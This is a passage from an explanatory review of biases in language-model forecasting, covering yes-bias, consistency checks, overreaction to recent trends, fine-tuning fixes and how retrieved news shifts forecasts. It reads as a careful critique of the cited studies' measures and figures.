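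Post-training can also remove a lean. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested forecasts about scientific hypotheses, half of which the evidence supported. The average forecast was some way from 50% before the researchers trained a model with a proper scoring rule, a reward such as the Brier score that is highest on average when the model reports its actual probability estimate. This training brought the average to about 50%. Telling models that half the hypotheses were supported helped less. Because the outcomes were known, the test measured bias and not just inconsistency.

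The effect of post-training may also depend on the task. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports that most models leaned toward "no" when asked about moral dilemmas, so their advice could change with the wording of the question. According to PsyPost, the chat version of Llama 3.1 had a strong yes–no bias in that study, but the base version did not. On OptimismBench's probability questions, Llama chat models lean toward "yes".

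### Context, warnings and recommendations

A model's estimates depend heavily on the details in the scenario. Cho and Koshiyama added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to each scenario, for example that a founder had ten years of industry experience or had never run a startup. The encouraging sentences raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and the discouraging ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The difference between the encouraging and discouraging versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet, several times the gap between the models' implied chances of success.

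These changes may be justified, because a founder's experience is relevant evidence. Whether 20 points is too much depends on how often experienced and inexperienced founders succeed, which invented scenarios cannot show. Either way, a user who describes a plan slightly more favourably can expect a noticeably higher forecast.

The researchers also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 (the figures are rounded). They compare this drop with the model's score of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias, but the two figures are not comparable. If the model had lowered its success answers by 3.6 points and raised its failure answers by the same amount, it would have become less optimistic, but its score would not have changed.

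The drop also doesn't show that the model was too optimistic before the warning, since a model with accurate estimates might lower them too if told that they are probably too high. The experiment does suggest that a general warning has a small effect, at least on this model.

The score can change sign depending on the question. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the researchers asked each model how strongly it would recommend a course of action and, separately, its alternative, on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). Six of the seven models had negative scores, including GPT-5.4 at −37.4 and Llama 3.3-70B at −69.6. When the models instead rated the importance of opportunities and risks, all seven scores were positive.

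Cho and Koshiyama interpret these results as caution about recommendations and extra attention to opportunities. But the score has the same weakness here as before, because these ratings, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 100. Llama's score of −69.6 means that its ratings for the two recommendations added up to about 30, an average of 15 each. It advised against both acting and not acting, which doesn't show a preference for caution. Similarly, a model that rates both the opportunities and the risks as important will have a positive score.

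### What consistency checks can prove

OptimismBench is one of many consistency checks, which test whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which. Passing the check doesn't prove that the forecasts are right.

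The simplest counterexample, from Paleka and colleagues, is a forecaster that answers 50% to everything and so passes the check on opposite questions. Among real models, those that failed this check more badly tended to have worse Brier scores on questions from forecasting websites (r = 0.60), but the correlation reversed on questions written from news articles (r = −0.36). Checks on conditional probabilities (the chance of one event if another happens) were a better guide to accuracy on both sets.

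A model can also pass one check and fail another. Cho and Koshiyama found that, on questions in English, Sonnet never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But when the evidence in a scenario became steadily stronger, a third of its estimates moved in the wrong direction.

The result also depends on how the tester asks. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models about related future events. When the questions came in separate chats, the models' answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they came in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) found a similar result with dice. When a Gemma model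 could reason about an event and its opposite together, its two probabilities were more accurate and almost always added up to 100%.

Users can therefore reduce yes-bias by asking both questions in one prompt. But an optimistic model could still answer 70% and 30%.

Correcting inconsistent answers afterwards has the same limit. The smallest change that makes the answers to two opposite questions add up to 100% replaces them with the implied chances calculated above, so 60% and 60% become 50% and 50%. If the event happens, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.50. This correction never increases the pair's combined error, but it doesn't change the optimist's 70% and 30%, which already add up to 100%.

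With other kinds of related questions, it is less clear which answer to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts contradict each other, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it wrong.

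Yuan and colleagues tested several corrections on a GPT-5.1 system with web search. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Having an untrained language model reconcile them made the score 4.0% worse, although the results were just as consistent. The best method, training a small model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts, improved the score by 9.3% but left some inconsistencies. Without the reasoning, the gain was only 2.7%, so most of the improvement came from the extra evidence.

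The newest models pass the simple checks more easily. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model's probabilities for a full set of possibilities typically added up to within two points of 100%, even when it gave them in answer to separate requests. But the questions came with records from which a model could work out the answers, and OptimismBench's vague scenarios may be harder to answer consistently.

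Potash also used a more demanding check, which compared each model's direct answer with its own calculated figure. One item asks whether a factory will close, based on reports from sources that may be careful or careless. Suppose a newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and the factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if it is and a 37.4% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of closure is then 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4%, or 30.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 gave direct answers within two percentage points of their calculated figures on average, but other models had larger gaps. These gaps had no common direction, as Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be too high compared with its calculated ones and Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be too low.

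Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning of error when the outcome is unknown, but which answer is better depends on the model. Where the gap was large, the calculated figure was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% for Haiku.

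## Why do AI forecasts follow recent trends too far?

Some forecasting errors are optimistic or pessimistic depending on what has just happened. A model may forecast a company's sales too high after a jump and too low after a drop. This is overreaction, which means changing a forecast more than the new information warrants.

How far a forecast should move depends on the persistence of the series, which is the share of a deviation from the long-run average that carries over, on average, to the next period. Suppose a series has a long-run average of 0 and a persistence of 0.2, and a shock pushes it to 10. The right forecast for the next value is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so a model that forecasts 5 has overreacted by 3. If the shock had pushed the series to −10 instead, the right forecast would be −2, and a model that overreacted by the same amount would forecast −5.

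If rises and falls are equally common, these errors average out to zero, so a model can overreact badly and still show no bias over a large set of questions. But a user who asks only after good news will get forecasts that are consistently too optimistic.

### An experiment with known persistence

Overreaction is hard to measure in real data because nobody knows exactly what the right forecast was. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, avoided this problem by generating the series themselves. They gave each of 207 online participants a series with one of six levels of persistence, ranging from 0, where each value is independent of the one before, to 1, where the series is a random walk and the best forecast is the latest value. The random shocks had a standard deviation of 20.

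Participants first saw a chart of 40 past values. Then, in each of 40 rounds, they forecast the next two values and saw one new value. More accurate forecasts earned more money.

The researchers measured the persistence implied by people's forecasts, which is how much the forecasts rose, on average, when the latest value was one unit higher. For the random walk it was about 1, which is correct. People overreacted most when the true persistence was 0, meaning the latest value didn't help predict the next one. The implied persistence was then about 0.45, so after a value of 10 people tended to forecast about 4.5 instead of 0.

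The forecasters had enough data to do better, since a standard regression on the past values gave nearly correct forecasts. In a second experiment with 204 MIT students, giving half of them the general formula for the series made no detectable difference.

### The error-on-revision test

Economists also have a test that works when the true persistence is unknown. It uses two forecasts of the same value, one made two periods ahead and one made a period later, after a new value has arrived. The difference between them is the revision. The test fits this equation to many forecasts:

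outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

The left side is the forecast error, with the opposite sign from the signed error in earlier sections. If a forecaster uses new information correctly, the revision does not predict the error, and b is zero. A negative b means outcomes tend to fall short of the forecast after upward revisions and exceed it after downward ones, so the revisions were too large. In the example above, if the old forecast was 0, the model revises it up by 5 and the outcome is on average 3 below the new forecast, so b is −3/5, or −0.6.

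Afrouzi and colleagues warn that b is an unreliable measure of the size of the overreaction. Random variation in the forecasts is enough to make b negative, because a forecast that happens to be too high increases the revision and lowers the error. The problem is most serious when persistence is 0, because past values then don't help predict the outcome and b depends only on how the forecasts vary. If the old and new forecasts vary equally, b is −0.5 whatever the reason they vary. For example, b is −0.5 both for a forecaster who always predicts a tenth of the latest value and for one who always predicts nine-tenths of it.

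### Overreaction in Qwen3-32B

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They gave the model the values as numbers rather than as a chart. The coefficient b was negative and statistically significant at every level of persistence, ranging from −0.456 for series with no persistence to −0.260 for the random walk.

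The table also compares the standard deviation of Qwen's next-period forecasts with the long-run standard deviation of correct forecasts, which is calculated from the persistence and the size of the shocks.

| Persistence | Coefficient b | Standard deviation of correct forecasts | Standard deviation of Qwen's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | 0 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | 4.1 | 21.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
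| 0.6 | −0.362 | 15.0 | 24.9 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | no fixed value | 164.3 |

The first coefficient is close to the −0.5 that almost any varying forecasts would produce, so its size means little. The standard deviations are better evidence. With no persistence, the correct forecast is always 0, but Qwen's forecasts varied almost as much as the series itself. This excess variation was smaller for more persistent series, which resembles the human pattern.

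These figures show that the forecasts varied too much, but not whether they followed the latest value. Gao and colleagues tested this more directly with stocks. They gave Qwen the past 12 monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. The test covered 2016 to 2024 and produced 51,724 forecasts.

In Qwen's forecasts, the latest month's return had a weight of 0.394. If one stock's return that month was 10 percentage points higher than another's, the forecast for that stock was about 3.9 points higher, other things being equal. The return from the month before had a weight of 0.111, and earlier months had less. Chen and colleagues found the same emphasis on recent returns in ChatGPT's forecasts. For actual returns, the weight on the latest month was −0.048, so a stock that had done 10 points better tended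 to do about half a point worse the next month.

Qwen's forecasts and the actual returns both averaged 1.1% a month. A test of average bias would therefore have shown no problem, even though stocks with higher forecasts later had slightly lower returns.

### Why larger models did better

Some older but larger models came close to the right answers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment on six models, with 100 series at each level of persistence. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made one-period-ahead forecasts that implied a persistence close to the true value. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the researchers class as smaller, overreacted much as people do.

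The three larger models also overreacted when they forecast five periods ahead, but these errors may be small in absolute terms. With a persistence of 0.2, a shock of 10 shrinks to about 0.003 after five periods (10 × 0.2⁵). A model that forecasts 0.3 instead is off by only about 0.3, yet its implied persistence is 0.5, far above the true 0.2, because 10 × 0.5⁵ is about 0.3.

Model size could explain why Qwen3-32B did worse than GPT-4, since Bini and colleagues found a difference between large and small models from the same companies. But the two studies also differed in other ways:

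- **Measure.** Bini and colleagues estimated implied persistence, while Gao and colleagues used b, which can be strongly negative even when overreaction is slight. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's forecasts also varied far too much.
- **Question.** Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the latest value, while Bini and colleagues asked for the future values themselves. A cautious model that answers "no change" is in effect forecasting that the latest value will last, which is a large overreaction if persistence is low.
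- **Presentation.** Bini and colleagues showed the models charts and asked for five rounds of forecasts, keeping the whole conversation in the prompt. Qwen saw lists of numbers.

There is some evidence against the second explanation. Princeton (2026), a set of notes on a talk about stock forecasts, reports that models' expectations were largely the same whether the question asked for returns, which are changes, or prices, which are levels. That result may not carry over to abstract series. Running both sets of models with both prompts would settle the question and cost little.

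More information about the series did not help the larger models either. When Bini and colleagues told the models the general formula, the models' forecasts one period ahead became more biased. The same information had made no difference to the MIT students.

### Do newer models still overreact?

Nobody appears to have published results from the number-series experiment on the leading models of late 2026. Tests on related tasks suggest that overreaction has become less common in some settings but still occurs.

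In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put 15 models in a simulated market where six forecasters predict the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. The market price depends on the average forecast, so prices rise when the forecasters expect them to.

Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 throughout, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini stayed at or very near 60. In markets made up only of o3-mini or Qwen3-14B, the price rose above 300 in every run before falling. Qwen3-32B, the model that Gao and colleagues tested, produced such bubbles in 40% of its runs. Human participants had produced them in five of six markets.

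The newer models could calculate the value of 60 from the dividend and the interest rate without looking at past prices, so their good results do not prove that they read trends correctly. When the researchers put Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini in separate markets, each with five copies of Qwen3-14B, both models first forecast 60 and then began to follow the trend. This was sensible because the other forecasters were pushing the price along the trend, and following a trend is an error only when the trend is weaker than the forecast assumes.

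Overreaction also appears outside number series. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose which chemical and biological experiments to run next. A second model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best candidate. All five overreacted to new results, most strongly to the first batch. This is stronger evidence than a negative coefficient alone because the researchers corrected for measurement noise, which can make even a rational forecaster appear to overreact.

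In *BayesBench* (2026), larger models were better at distinguishing coins with different biases, but they could also move their predictions too far toward the extremes after a series of tosses.

Written reasoning can help or hurt. Filbry and colleagues found that switching on models' reasoning modes brought their updates much closer to what probability theory requires. Saxena and colleagues found the opposite effect in one model, Qwen3-14B, which produced bubbles with reasoning on and none with it off. They suggest that a model needs some ability to extrapolate a trend to create a bubble, but that a still more capable model works out the fundamental value instead.

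In two studies of real stocks, by contrast, AI forecasts seem too cautious. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), Guo, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 tools to look up prices and news. The typical forecast was only 37% to 44% as large as the price move that followed. In *LEAF* (2026), leading models avoided the "Strong Up" and "Strong Down" categories.

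Forecasts of stock returns should vary less than the returns themselves, because much of a stock's movement is unpredictable. If the evidence supports an expected return of 1%, 1% is the right forecast even though the stock may rise by 8% or fall by 6%. Qwen's stock forecasts had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, about half that of the actual returns (8.9 points), and still put far too much weight on the latest month. A model can therefore predict smaller moves than occur and still overreact to recent returns. Guo and colleagues did not report how much weight the models put on recent returns, so their results don't show whether the models overreacted.

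*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) compared official economic figures with estimates from GPT-5, Qwen3-235B and two other models. All four models tended to miss turning points. Extending recent trends would cause this mistake, but so would reacting too slowly to new data.

### Financial text, human raters or a general habit?

Gao and colleagues propose two sources for the overreaction. One is the financial text in the training data, such as news articles, analyst reports and investment forums, which often describes recent winners as likely to keep winning. The other is post-training, in which human raters may prefer answers that extend recent trends because they share that belief.

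They did not test either explanation, and both have problems. Qwen overreacted to abstract numbers that had nothing to do with finance, so a habit learned from financial writing would have to carry over to other series. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also trained on human preferences, yet their forecasts one period ahead were nearly right. Such training therefore doesn't always cause overreaction, though it could contribute to it in some models.

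Gao and colleagues tested only the chat version of Qwen, so their results do not show whether the model already overreacted before post-training.

A third possibility is that models learn a general habit of continuing number sequences from the latest values. This habit would usually work well, because many series that people write about, such as prices, populations and sales, are highly persistent. It would cause the largest errors in series with low persistence, as in Qwen's results. In *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025), a model also explained its forecasts mainly in terms of the latest values, though such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its answer.

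Afrouzi and colleagues explain human overreaction in a similar way. In their theory, the latest value comes to mind automatically, while recalling older values takes effort. People therefore let the latest value influence their estimate of the long-run average. That estimate matters more for distant forecasts, which would explain why people overreact more at longer horizons. A language model has all 40 values in its prompt, so it does not need to recall them, but it may still give the last few too much weight.

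The general habit is the simplest explanation for errors on abstract series, though no experiment has yet separated it from the other two explanations. Training alone also cannot explain the extrapolation, because changing a setting, without retraining, changed whether Qwen3-14B extrapolated.

### Correction by fine-tuning

Instructions only partly reduced Qwen's overreaction. When Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a sophisticated rational investor, its weight on the latest stock return rose slightly, from 0.394 to 0.430. When they described extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it, the weight fell to 0.234, but stocks with higher forecasts still tended to have lower returns.

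The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of the task. They left its original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, which costs a few hundred dollars for a model of this size. For the number series, they used about 30,000 examples, each paired with the mathematically correct forecast.

On new series, b was between −0.073 and −0.003 and no longer statistically significant at any level of persistence. The standard deviation of the next-period forecasts moved much closer to the correct value, falling from 18.9 to 4.0 where the correct value is 0, and from 21.3 to 9.5 where it is 8.7.

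The forecasts two periods ahead remained poor. For series with no persistence, their average rose from 3.0 before fine-tuning to 6.0 after, although the long-run average of the series was 0. They also varied about three times as much as the next-period forecasts. This extra variation makes the revisions larger without making the errors larger, which pulls b toward zero. The insignificant coefficients therefore overstate how complete the correction was.

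For stocks, nobody knows the correct forecast, so Gao and colleagues trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. The weight on the latest month fell from 0.394 to −0.120, meaning the model now predicted that recent winners would do worse than other stocks.

Actual returns tended to reverse, but the fine-tuned model overcorrected, predicting reversals about two and a half times as large as those that occurred. The weight in actual returns was −0.048, with a standard error of about 0.026, so a plausible range is roughly −0.10 to 0.

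The forecasts did become somewhat informative after fine-tuning. When one stock's forecast was 5 percentage points higher than another's, its actual return was about 0.7 points higher on average. Before fine-tuning, it was about 0.4 points lower. The predicted differences between stocks were still too large, so an investor would need to divide them by about seven before using them.

Fine-tuning also made the forecasts too optimistic. The average forecast rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the average actual return, to 2.9%. Compounded over a year, 2.9% a month comes to about 41%, compared with 14% for the actual average.

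## How do news and familiar stories push a forecast up or down?

Most forecasting systems read the news before they answer, and doing so greatly improved the accuracy of Alur and colleagues' system. But the forecast then depends on what journalists chose to report, which articles the system kept and how the writers told the story. Each of these can add a bias the model did not already have.

### How a system forecasts from the news

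Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used a typical design. Given a yes-or-no question, their system works in five steps:

1. The model writes five search queries, and the system adds the question itself.
2. A search program finds the 20 articles whose text is most similar to the queries.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten articles rated 4 or higher.
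4. The model condenses these articles into bullet points.
5. The model reasons its way to a probability five times, and the system takes the median.

The queries name the event, so they mostly find articles that discuss it as a possibility. A search on whether a minister will resign turns up calls for the minister to go, because newspapers don't regularly report that a minister is still in office. Those articles then get higher relevance ratings than reports of the minister's ordinary work.

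Summaries can add their own bias. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, cite research in which language models' summaries made neutral or negative text more positive. They also note that companies that fail or quietly leave the stock market get little coverage, so a system that relies on company news could underestimate how often companies fail.

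In the last step, the model may treat coverage of an event as evidence that it will happen. Coverage is evidence only if it is more common before events that happen than before events that don't. Suppose 15% of possible events happen, and articles discuss 90% of those beforehand and 80% of the rest. Finding such articles should raise the probability from 15% to only 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.68), or about 17%.

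### Search made two small models lean further toward yes

Lu and Zhang tested the system on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which 15% resolved yes. It searched 17.4 million news articles and could use only those that a web crawler had collected before the forecast date. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models. The table also includes a cautious version of the Qwen system, which kept at most five articles and was told to stress base rates and discount speculative coverage.

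| System | Average forecast | Bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no search | 0.33 | +0.18 | 0.159 |
| Qwen, search | 0.49 | +0.34 | 0.250 |
| Qwen, search, cautious version | 0.39 | +0.24 | 0.184 |
| Hermes, no search | 0.42 | +0.27 | 0.192 |
| Hermes, search | 0.48 | +0.33 | 0.226 |

A constant forecast of 15% would have scored 0.127, better than all five.

Search made the forecasts worse almost entirely by increasing their bias. It raised Qwen's squared bias by about 0.083, which is most of the 0.091 rise in its Brier score. For Hermes, the increase in squared bias accounts for the whole change in Brier score. Both models became slightly better at telling events that happened from events that did not, so the articles contained some useful information.

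Forecasts also rose with the number of articles, from an average of 0.20 when the system kept none to 0.46 when it kept three to five. Part of that rise may be justified, since events with more coverage may be more likely to happen. But a bias of +0.34 is too large for this to be the main explanation.

The harm was smaller when the system made a separate forecast from each article, made another without any articles, and took the median. This improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. Using the articles separately prevents several on the same possibility from seeming to confirm one another. The cautious version did better still, but it changed both the instructions and the filter, so it is unclear which change helped. Neither version scored as well as Qwen did without search.

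These results show how search can bias forecasts in one direction, but they don't show that the leading systems have such a bias. Tests on past events can also make search look better than it is, because some search results reveal information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their results did. For example, a system forecasting whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 could search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article saying that it had.

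### Where added news helped and where it hurt

The effect of news may depend on the subject. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, put 150 questions from forecasting websites, 25 in each of six categories, to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question was created. The table shows the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models.

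| Category | Without news | With news | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |

Accuracy over all categories barely changed, from 64% to 62%. The changes within categories are larger but uncertain, because a 12-point change is only three questions per model and all the models answered the same questions. GPT-5 did not get worse in any category, and its overall accuracy rose from 63% to 66%, while the other three models lost two to four points each. This is consistent with stronger models using news better, but these differences are also only a few questions.

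The paper's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its reported Brier score on them is 0.40. If it had given each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, the score could not have been above 0.34.

Karkar and Chopra identify three ways news misled models: the models overweighted recent events, overweighted rumours, or changed how they interpreted the question.

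Their example of the first is a question from 11 June 2025 about whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 points two days later. Without news, the model didn't know the index's current level. It put the chance at about 10% if the index stood at 5,800 and at 50% to 65% if it had reached 6,000, and its overall forecast was 34%. With news, it read that the index had recently returned to 6,000 and that several banks had raised their targets. Its forecast rose to 54%, but the index did not finish above 6,050.

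This is weaker evidence of recency bias than it seems. The articles gave the model the index's approximate level, and the model's earlier reasoning already supported a forecast of 50% or more at that level. The more obvious mistake was the model's estimate that the index rises by at least 0.8% over two days about half the time. If daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%, a rise that large happens less than 30% of the time.

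The rumour example asked whether tariffs on China would go above 150% by the end of June. After reading reports of rates as high as 145%, the model raised its probability from 12% to 42%, but the tariffs did not pass 150%. (The main text says the model switched its answer to yes, but in the appendix it answered no both times.) Here too, part of the increase was reasonable, because tariffs were already close to the threshold.

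News can push a forecast down as well as up. In the clearest error, the model was forecasting whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Most of the news excerpts were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. Its probability fell from 58% to 35%, but applications did open in March.

### Reacting too strongly to a story

"Overreaction story" can refer to two errors. A model may overreact to a vivid account of events, or it may repeat the familiar claim that the market has overreacted and so predict a rebound.

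A vivid account should not move a forecast further than a dry one that contains the same facts. Cho and Koshiyama's experiment with one added sentence cannot test this, because the added sentences contained new facts.

Models barely distinguish facts from hearsay. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models short everyday scenes and asked how likely a statement about each scene was. Jhang then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For instance, if the ground is wet and people carry umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less certain. Some versions presented the new sentence as something the model had learned, and others as something "someone said".

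The new sentences moved the probabilities by 16 to 29 points in the expected direction across 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Presenting them as hearsay reduced the movement by only 2 to 9 points in 13 set-ups and made almost no difference in the other two. This suggests that an unconfirmed report can move a forecast almost as much as a confirmed one. The test doesn't prove an error, because there is no agreed figure for how much to discount an anonymous claim.

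Repetition may make this worse. Jhang cites a study in which models preferred institutional sources to individuals and social media until the less credible source's claim appeared several times. News searches often return repeated claims. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) found in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* that 55% of 4.57 million financial articles were follow-ups to a story already running.

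However, Jhang also cites EvolveCast, which reports that models tend to change their forecasts too little in response to news. It tested models on 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items, but did not directly compare the size of their changes with the size of people's.

A trading experiment gives better evidence that models can respond to news that has no predictive value. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade 56 large US stocks in simulations of 2020, 2022 and 2026. All five models that traded regularly, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, were more likely to buy stocks with more positive news. But a stock's news score had almost no correlation (0.004) with its performance relative to the market over the next five days.

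Wang then removed the headlines for two of the models, and their returns changed by an average of −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). Giving them headlines about the wrong companies made no statistically significant difference either. The test covered large, closely watched companies, whose prices probably reflect news quickly, so headlines may be more useful elsewhere.

Asking a model to tell a story can also make its forecasts less accurate. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave models the same news articles with two prompts. One asked directly for a probability, and the other asked for a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day the question resolves. Brier scores worsened with the script, from 0.135 to 0.199 for OpenAI's o3 and from 0.154 to 0.184 for GPT-4.1, though Qwen3-235B did slightly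 better with it. The scores don't show whether the scripts made the forecasts too high or too low.

### Predicting that the market will rebound

Financial writers often say that investors have overreacted and that a fallen share price will recover. A contrarian investor acts on this idea by buying stocks that have fallen and selling those that have risen. A momentum investor does the opposite.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested whether models prefer momentum or contrarian reasoning about stocks. For each of 427 large US companies, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent arguments for buying and selling the stock, with one side using momentum reasoning and the other contrarian. Each argument predicted a price change of exactly 5%. Each view supported buying as often as selling, so a general preference for buying could not favour either one.

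All six models chose the contrarian side more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Scout. The size of the preference is less certain. Mistral's gap of 31 percentage points was not significant even though DeepSeek's smaller gap of 25 points was highly significant, so the number of usable answers probably differed a lot between models.

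The preference was also hard to change. Even when the predicted move was 15% in the opposing arguments and only 5% in the preferred ones, most models switched sides less than 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues caution that a reasoning model might simply compare the two numbers, so the results may not apply to newer models.

A contrarian model should predict falls after rises as readily as rebounds after falls, unless it also leans toward buying. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, found that several open models leaned toward buying when the arguments for buying and selling were balanced. Llama 4 Scout had one of the strongest leans, and it also favoured contrarian arguments in the earlier study. A model with both tendencies would be especially likely to predict rebounds.

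In other tests, models followed the trend instead. Qwen3-32B predicted that recent returns would continue when it saw only numbers. The models in Wang's experiment tended to sell the stocks that had fallen furthest from their highest price of the past year. During the 2020 crash, they cut the share of their money in stocks from 69% at the market's peak to 14% at its low, and they missed much of the recovery. Whether a model follows a trend or bets against it may depend on whether it reads numbers, arguments or a mixture of prices and headlines.

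### How to test a rebound forecast

Lee and colleagues measured which argument the models chose, but not whether prices later rebounded. Stock returns reversed slightly from month to month in the data used to test Qwen, so a contrarian forecast is not necessarily wrong.

A fair test needs forecasts made before the outcome, each with a direction, a size and an end date. The tester then measures the stock's abnormal return, which is its return minus the part explained by the overall market. If a stock usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and it rises 3% while the market rises 2%, its abnormal return is 3% − 2.4% = 0.6%.

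A test of a trading forecast must use the first price available after the forecast. Wang tested a rule that bought stocks after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, because it could use evening headlines to trade at that afternoon's closing price. When it had to wait for the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

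The test also needs a comparison group. Kargarzadeh and colleagues measured abnormal returns around 1.68 million news events from 2023 to 2026. Between the sixth and twentieth trading days after the news, stocks fell by about 0.6% relative to their benchmark, whether the news was good or bad. Stocks with neutral news fell too, so the decline after good news does not by itself show that investors had been too enthusiastic. After the researchers subtracted this background decline, the average effect of both good and bad news was within 0.02 percentage points of zero.

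On average, prices did not rebound after bad news in this period, but the results differed by type of news. After earnings reports, prices moved another 0.22% in the direction of the news, which means investors had underreacted. After stories about the wider economy, prices moved back by 0.34%. Product launches were followed by a smaller reversal of 0.18%, which was only borderline significant after correcting for the 17 types of news tested. A model that expects a rebound after every disappointing earnings report would therefore usually predict the wrong direction.

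These effects are far smaller than the 5% moves in Lee and colleagues' prompts. The news data come from a commercial product made by Zanista AI, where some of the researchers work. A language model judged whether each article was positive or negative.

A tester could check whether the overreaction story itself biases a model by asking for each forecast twice, with and without the claim that investors have overreacted. If the claim raises the predicted rebounds above the actual ones, it is biasing the forecasts upward.

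### When the wording of the news carries into the forecast

The way writers describe events can also affect a forecast. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 65 Polymarket questions about territory in the war in Ukraine, such as whether Russia would capture a town by a given date. They asked three models to predict the market price seven days ahead, first with only basic market information and then with English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments.

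The models' forecasts of Russian success were on average 2.0 percentage points above the later market price with basic information and 3.4 points above it with the English-language material. The increase was 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4 for GPT-5-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase of 0.5 was not statistically significant. The market prices were about 3.5 points too high compared with the actual outcomes, so the models' errors were probably larger than these gaps.

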